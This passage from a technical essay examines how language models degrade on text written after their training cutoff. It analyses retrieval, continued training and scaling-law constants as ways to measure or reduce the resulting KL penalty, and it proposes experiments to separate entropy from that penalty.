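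Results for newer models are mixed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that a study by Zhu and colleagues found that newer and more capable models often deteriorate faster on tasks about events after their release. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compares nine models on human-written puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier and on puzzles posted after the models' training cutoffs. Accuracy fell less for Claude Opus 5.5 (from 66.7% to 60.7%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (from 76.7% to 66.7%) than for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (from 49.7% to 33.9%) and Grok 4.7 (from 56.5% to 32.0%).

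The puzzle results come from only 56 recent puzzles, and each drop has a standard error of about 8 points. Only the three largest drops exceed twice their standard error. The weaker models could have seen more of the old puzzles in training, or the recent puzzles could be harder in ways that affect weaker models more. These explanations cannot be distinguished with these data, and neither involves a KL penalty on the language of later years.

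On this evidence, larger models have lower losses on new text, but nobody has shown that the gap in loss between an outdated model and an up-to-date one of the same size grows more slowly for larger models than for smaller ones.

### How much current text in the prompt helps

A model can also get new information from its context. The input then includes the variable whose absence caused the conditional shift. For example, if the prompt contains today's news report, a model asked who is prime minister only has to find the name in the report.

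New words show how strong this effect can be. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the old model's perplexity on 287 new words. It was 695 at a word's first appearance in a document and 76 at the second, provided the first was still in the model's memory, which is a reduction of 2.2 nats without any change to the parameters. If the first appearance had dropped out of memory, the perplexity at the second was 2,719. Part of the 2.2 nats has nothing to do with ageing, because any word becomes more likely after it has occurred once, but there are no matching figures for the control to show how large that part is.

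They also tested models on 10,000 questions from 2009 about news articles, with the relevant article in the prompt. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer. In this test, supplying the article removed any measurable disadvantage for the older model. However, that model was only a year out of date, and the researchers chose the right article for it.

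A system that searches for its own sources must find a current document and rely on it over an older answer from training. The NewsQA result is therefore closer to retrieval's best case than to its typical performance. It also covers only questions whose answer is a passage in the article. Accuracy on other tasks may still vary with the date. When Thomas and colleagues gave two GPT-5.6 models a passage with its citations hidden, along with the titles and abstracts of the candidate papers, accuracy was lower for more recent papers. Outdated training may not be the cause, since the task may have become harder, for example if recent papers cite more works.

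Retrieval is less effective at reducing the loss on ordinary text. Retrieving a report on an election makes the winner's name predictable, but it does not correct the model's predictions about unrelated topics, formats and phrasing. Those errors hardly matter to a user who wants a correct answer, but they could account for a large part of the remaining penalty in average log loss.

Updating the parameters on the test stream can correct some of these wider expectations. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the old model on each document, then trained it on that document before testing it on the next. This lowered the loss by 0.013 nats per word on WMT and 0.029 on CustomNews, about a fifth of the gap in each case. On arXiv abstracts the loss fell by 0.095 nats, more than the whole gap. The original arXiv training set was only 0.72 GB, and the control received no updates, so the extra text probably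 helped for reasons besides its date.

On WMT, the perplexity of the new words fell from 110 to 66. Because these words are rare, this accounts for only about a quarter of the total gain there. Updating only the bias terms, 198,000 of the 287 million parameters, worked nearly as well as updating all of them. But the updated model became worse at predicting some of the older text, and its disadvantage on news continued to grow, though more slowly.

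### An experiment to settle the effect of scale

The missing experiment is a version of the yearly grid with several model sizes. For models with $N$ parameters, let

$$G_N(s,t) = L_N(s,t) - L_N(t,t).$$

Increasing model size slows the decay in performance if $G_N$ rises more slowly with $t-s$ as $N$ increases. The control must be the same size because a larger model lowers both losses, so a lower $L_N(s,t)$ alone doesn't show slower decay.

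Existing models cover parts of such a grid. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families with fixed cutoffs, including TiMaGPT, which has one model for each year from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. The TiMaGPT models are all roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, so they differ in date but not in scale. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection includes a modern counterpart to the 1930 model that has the same architecture and training compute.

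That pair differs in more than date, because the old text comes from scanned books and newspapers. Levine and colleagues found that errors from conventional scanning reduced learning efficiency to 30% of what clean transcriptions gave. On knowledge tests, removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap to the modern model. They suspect that scanning errors and different subject matter explain most of the remaining gap.

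A workable version could train models with 400 million, 2 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on text from only one of 2014, 2018 and 2022, with 20 tokens per parameter. Testing all nine models on held-out text from all three years would give, at each size, two tests four years ahead and one test eight years ahead. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, each 13-billion-parameter model would need about a thousand times as much compute as one of the models in the existing grid. Repeating runs at the smallest size would show how much the results vary by chance.

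The training text would have to come from the same websites in the same proportions each year, so that changes in crawling are not mistaken for changes in language. Every training set would also have to exclude the test documents and near-copies of them. Otherwise the larger controls would memorize more of them, $L_N(t,t)$ would be too low, and larger models would appear to age faster, as LLaMA 65B did on Wikipedia. Reporting results separately for new names, numbers and other words, with and without current articles in the prompt, would show where any benefit of scale comes from.

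If the four-year gap were 0.10 nats per word at 400 million parameters and 0.05 at 13 billion, and the eight-year gap also halved, the larger model's performance would decay half as fast. If the gaps stayed the same or widened with size, larger models would still predict new text better, but they would need fresh data at least as much.

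## Can scaling curves reveal the penalty?

Developers of language models routinely fit scaling laws, equations that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text. They include a constant, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The limit theorem describes the same quantity, so if the test text differs from the training text, the constant should include the KL penalty. But the constant also includes the entropy of the test text, and researchers can estimate their sum only by extrapolation.

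### What the constant term measures

The most common form comes from work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five quantities to the losses of many small models. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trace this form to a classical division of error into entropy, error from too few parameters and error from too little data. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues interpret $E$ as the entropy of natural text, because it remains however large the model and data set become.

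That reading requires test text from the training distribution. On a shifted test set, and with a well-specified family, $E$ estimates $H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_t)$.

Even without a shift, $E$ exceeds the entropy if the model family is misspecified. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) treats text prediction as many small tasks, and in its theory $E$ depends partly on how many of them the architecture can express.

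The entropy depends on how much context the model can use. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how uncertainty about the next token falls as a model gets more of the preceding text. Several architectures gave the same values, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) identifies the constant with the entropy of the output given the input, and divides it into uncertainty that more context could resolve and uncertainty from the ambiguity of the task. On this account, adding a retrieved document to the input can lower the constant.

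### Separating entropy from the penalty

A single curve with $E = 2.00$ nats could come from text with an entropy of 2.00 and no penalty, or from text with an entropy of 1.90 and a penalty of 0.10. Both would produce the same loss at every model size and every amount of data. To tell them apart, one needs a second curve from models trained on the target distribution and tested on the same text. The entropy cancels when one constant is subtracted from the other:

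$$E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m^*) - \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|m_0).$$

As before, $m^*$ is the best model in the family for the old data, and $m_0$ is the best for the target. The difference is the part of the penalty due to the shift, which is the whole penalty if the family is well specified.

As an invented example, suppose the models are so large that only the amount of data, $D$, matters. The old-data curve is $2.00 + 45D^{-0.2}$ and the target-data curve is $1.90 + 40D^{-0.2}$.

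| Training tokens | Loss after training on old data | Loss after training on target data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.713 | 2.534 | 0.179 |
| 10 billion | 2.450 | 2.300 | 0.150 |
| 100 billion | 2.284 | 2.152 | 0.132 |
| Unlimited | 2.000 | 1.900 | 0.100 |

The constants differ by 0.10 nats, but even with 100 billion tokens the measured gap is about a third larger. Subtracting one trained model's loss from the other's would therefore overstate the penalty here.

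Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. If a researcher has only the first three rows, they might fit a constant, a coefficient and an exponent to each curve. If the last old-data loss is 0.005 nats too low and the last target-data loss is 0.005 nats too high, the fitted constants are 1.961 and 1.935, and the penalty appears to be 0.03 nats. If both errors have the opposite sign, it appears to be 0.17 nats.

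A gap between two trained models can have causes other than a KL penalty. Training on the wrong inputs can slow learning without leaving a lasting penalty, as in the earlier linear regression example. A small model may also be unable to represent both the old data and the target well. Varying the amount of data and the model size separately would help distinguish these causes.

| Cause of the gap | More old data, same model size | Larger models, ample data |
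|---|---|---|
| Lasting KL penalty | Levels off above zero | Remains |
| Slower learning | Keeps falling towards zero | Close to zero |
| Limited capacity | Levels off above zero | Falls towards zero |

### How precisely researchers know E

Fitted exponents depend heavily on the constant. For six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the constant changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten.

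In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigate why the loss of very large models appears to fall more slowly than a power law predicts. They divide the loss into three components and test 32 models whose sizes span five orders of magnitude. Only one component, which depends on how highly the model ranks the correct token, reliably follows a power law. They attribute the slowdown to the growing share of the other two. But a positive $E$ would also flatten the total loss curve, whether or not the components scale differently.

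*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares models that process images with and without a separate visual encoder. For each type of data, it fits one constant shared by both designs, 0.607 for text and 0.403 for multimodal data. To test how sensitive its results are to this constant, it sets the constant to other values and refits the rest of the scaling law. The paper describes the results as sensitivity ranges, not confidence intervals.

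The most recent estimate of $E$ for web text comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They tested 77 public models and 98 small character-level models on web pages from August 2026, to reduce overlap with the training data. Their central estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. Tokens for the Pythia models averaged about 4.7 bytes on this text, so the range spans about 0.35 nats per token. That span is more than twice the gap of about 0.15 nats for outdated models in *TiC-LM*.

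Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also use the same $E$ for every model family, although the families had different training data. This is reasonable if $E$ stands for the entropy of the test pages. But using one $E$ also means assuming that every family would reach this entropy with enough parameters, which rules out a lasting penalty. A penalty would have to appear elsewhere in the fit, for example as a lower exponent. Pythia has the lowest exponent of the public families, at 0.191, compared with 0.313 for the newer Delphi models. However, Pythia's fixed training budget would also flatten its curve, so the low exponent is weak evidence of a penalty.

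Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly measure how much the loss falls when several models' predictions are combined. This gain shrinks slowly with model size, with exponents of about 0.12 to 0.20 in the public families. The rest of the excess loss, which the combined models share, shrinks faster, with exponents of about 0.24 to 0.33. A KL penalty would mostly belong to the shared part, since models trained on the same outdated text tend to make the same mistakes about a new prime minister, so disagreement between models is a poor measure of the penalty. The size of the shared part depends on the estimate of $E$.

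### Early work on transfer

The scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 had no constant term, so it implied that loss would fall to zero with unlimited parameters and data. It therefore could not represent entropy or a penalty. According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, that work also looked at how models transfer to Wikipedia and books, and assumed a linear relationship between the losses.

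In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) studied models pretrained on a large language data set and then fine-tuned on a different distribution. They measured the benefit of pretraining as the extra target data that a model of the same size would need to match them if trained from scratch, an idea close to equivalent size. When target data were scarce, this amount followed a power law in the number of parameters and the size of the fine-tuning set. The result shows how much pretraining helps, but it doesn't give the loss that would remain if pretraining were unlimited.

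Two image recognition studies from 2021 do address a remaining error. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, the fitted floor for a given target task changed with the choice of pre-training task and the number of labelled examples. The target task was equally ambiguous in each case, so its ambiguity could not explain the whole floor. *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* also describes a constant transfer gap, but assumes for simplicity that the target task has no irreducible loss of its own. For text, the same assumption would count all the entropy as penalty.

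*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) gives the gap and the irreducible loss separate terms:

$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the amount of pre-training data, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $G$ is the transfer gap. With unlimited pre-training, the loss is still $G f^{-\beta}$ above $E$. For example, if $G = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the excess is 0.20 nats after 100,000 fine-tuning tokens and 0.08 after 10 million. This pattern supports the view that target data can remove a penalty that old data cannot. But the formula assumes as much, because $G f^{-\beta}$ must approach zero as $f$ grows, whatever the two distributions are.

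### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener and colleagues come closest to estimating the limit in the theorem. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six collections of web text, mathematics or code. They then related each model's loss on its own training distribution to its loss on another distribution:

$$L_{\text{target}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{target}|\text{train}}.$$

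The last term is that limit, the target loss of the best possible predictor of the training distribution. They estimated it by fitting a scaling law to the target losses of the 88 models trained on the same collection.

Extrapolating these curves to unlimited scale often gave a loss on another collection well above the loss from training on that collection directly. This happened even between SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, which seem similar. For models trained on web pages with little code, further improvement on web text brought smaller and smaller improvements on code.

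The table gives their constants, in nats per token, for the training text and for HellaSwag, a test in which models complete descriptions of everyday situations. The HellaSwag loss covers only the correct answer.

| Training data | Constant on its own text | Constant on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| SlimPajama | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.97 | 2.12 |
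| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 1.32 | 2.39 |
| StarCoder (code) | 0.85 | 2.48 |

All six HellaSwag constants include the same entropy. The constant for StarCoder is 0.40 nats higher than the one for FineWeb, and FineWeb's penalty cannot be negative. If the fits are right, training only on StarCoder leaves a penalty of at least 0.40 nats per token. This lower bound does not require a model trained on HellaSwag. StarCoder has the lowest constant on its own text, which shows only that code is easier to predict.

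The constants for the four general collections differ by at most 0.04 nats on HellaSwag. Changing the form of the scaling law moved SlimPajama's constant on its own text by the same amount, so these differences could come from the fitting. Some constants are also implausible. After training on FineWeb-Edu, the estimate for ARC-Easy, a test of school science, is 0.07 nats, which would mean that an unlimited model could predict the wording of correct answers almost perfectly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the constants fundamentally difficult to estimate and suspect that they cause many of the poor fits.

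*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models. Changing the training data moved the curves substantially, while changing the architecture, model size or optimizer had little effect. Llama and Mamba models gave almost the same curves despite their very different designs, so the gaps between data sets are less likely to come from a limit of one architecture.

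The gap between target and training loss can still change as models grow, because larger models in these experiments move further along the same curve and the gap can vary along it. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were also mostly similar in size, at around 420 million parameters. Their results support the claim that the data determine the curve, but leave its endpoint uncertain.

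### Captions and text in vision-language models

More recently, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured how the effect of a data mixture changes with model size. They trained models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on text and on images with captions. In some runs they mixed the two from the start. In others the model first learned from text alone, then from a mixture with a higher share of captions. Their law is

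$$L = L_0 + A\,D_{\text{base}}^{-\alpha} \pm B_0N^{-\gamma}\rho(R)\,\Phi + C N^{-\eta}.$$

$D_{\text{base}}$ is the amount of training data, with each type weighted by its usefulness for the loss in question. $R$ is the share of caption data in the final stage, and $\rho(R)$ rises from 0 to 1 as that share grows. $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1 as the final stage gets longer. The term with $\rho(R)$ raises the loss on text and lowers it on captions. Because $\Phi$ levels off, this term does not disappear with more data.

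The exponent $\gamma$ determines whether larger models reduce the effect. For captions it was 0.5, so quadrupling the model's size halves the gap between mixtures. For text it was 0.02, which Liew and colleagues treated as zero. If 0.02 were the true value, halving the gap would take about $10^{15}$ times as many parameters. Over the sizes they tested, the gap would shrink by only about 6%, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

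They also trained models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters on the same 56 billion tokens in different orders. The table gives the change in loss compared with mixing text and captions from the start.

| Final stage after text-only training | Captions, 300M | Captions, 1B | Text, 300M | Text, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% captions | −0.100 | −0.063 | +0.125 | +0.133 |
| Captions only | −0.159 | −0.095 | +2.904 | +2.828 |

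The caption results seem to reflect limited capacity, since the advantage of a caption-heavy final stage shrinks as the model grows. A KL penalty cannot explain the text loss increase of 0.125 to 0.133 nats in the 78% case, although the text results look more like a lasting penalty. Suppose text documents average 1,000 tokens and captions 50. If 22% of the tokens are text, about 1.4% of the documents are text, and the mixture bound limits the penalty to 4.3 nats per text document, or 0.004 nats per token. The measured increase is about thirty times as large, so it must have another cause, such as forgetting, limited capacity or too little training on the final mixture.

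The order of the training data also matters. Both schedules use the same text and captions, so maximum likelihood with equal weight on every example would have the same limit. The results differ because later examples have more influence on the final parameters, as in the cases of continued training discussed earlier.

When the final stage contains only captions, text is no longer part of the current training distribution, so the mixture bound does not apply. The increase in text loss was only 2.6% smaller in the larger model. This small difference could reflect a lasting penalty, but severe forgetting would produce the same result. Liew and colleagues excluded this case when fitting their text law because the models' language abilities had collapsed. Two model sizes are also too few to distinguish a constant increase from one that slowly shrinks as models grow.

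### A higher floor from lost information

A constant can rise for reasons unrelated to a wrong training distribution. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, study data that have lost information, for example through coarse rounding. They define $\rho$ as the share of the input's information about the output that survives, and propose

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}\rho^{-\nu} + E + \kappa(1-\rho)^\mu.$$

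Lost information here slows learning, which more data can offset, and adds a constant to the loss that no amount of data can remove. Han and colleagues contrast this with earlier laws that treat poor data as a smaller number of useful examples. Those laws predict the same final loss whatever the quality of the data.

For log loss, the added constant follows directly from the definition of mutual information. If $X'$ is the degraded version of the input $X$, then

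$$H(Y|X') - H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) - I(X';Y) = (1-\rho)\,I(X;Y).$$

If the original input provides 3 nats of information about the output and 10% of it is lost, the floor rises by 0.3 nats. This increase is real, but it is entropy, so a model trained on unlimited degraded data from the target would have the same floor. Comparing the two models' curves would therefore correctly show no KL penalty.

In experiments on text, images and speech, reversible changes to the input barely changed the scaling curves, while changes that destroyed information made them level off sooner. The language results are harder to interpret because rounding merged some tokens, which also made the output easier to predict. Han and colleagues report that log loss fell while perplexity rose, which is impossible if both are measured on the same outputs. The scaling curves' constants can be compared only when the models predict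 the same thing.

They also report recovering the data exponents to within 3% when applying the law to other types of change. This helps predict how fast the loss falls, but it does not test the added constant.

### What would tell the three views apart

If there is a limit to how much old data can help, the gap between models trained on old and target data should level off above zero as the amount of data grows, and should remain in larger models. If the case for broad data is right, the gap should be much smaller when the training mixture includes the target, with most of the extra loss near the start of each document. If weighting and updating can control the penalty, adding target data should shrink the gap even after the model has learned everything it can from old data. All three predictions could be correct, because they concern different training sets.

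The most useful measurement would vary parameters and training tokens separately, for both training distributions, and test every model on the same documents. Researchers could then fit the gap directly:

$$G(N,D) = \delta + uN^{-p} + vD^{-q}.$$

A positive $\delta$ would indicate a lasting penalty. The other terms would show how much of the gap comes from limited capacity or slow learning. The experiment proposed in the previous section would not be enough to separate these terms, because it uses 20 tokens per parameter, so $N$ and $D$ always rise together.

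Fitting the gap is less noisy than estimating two constants separately. A difficult document raises the loss of both models, so subtracting their losses document by document removes much of the noise. But extrapolation still magnifies the noise that remains. In the invented example, an error of 0.001 nats in the gap at 100 billion tokens changes the estimated penalty by about 0.008 nats. Researchers could check the method on artificial sources with known entropy and KL divergence before applying it to natural text.

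A third group of models could train on old data in which 1% of the documents come from the target. For documents of 1,000 tokens, the mixture bound limits their penalty to 0.0046 nats per token. If the measured gap were larger but fell with model size, limited model capacity would be the likely cause. If the gap fell only with more data, the models would still be learning to recognize the target.
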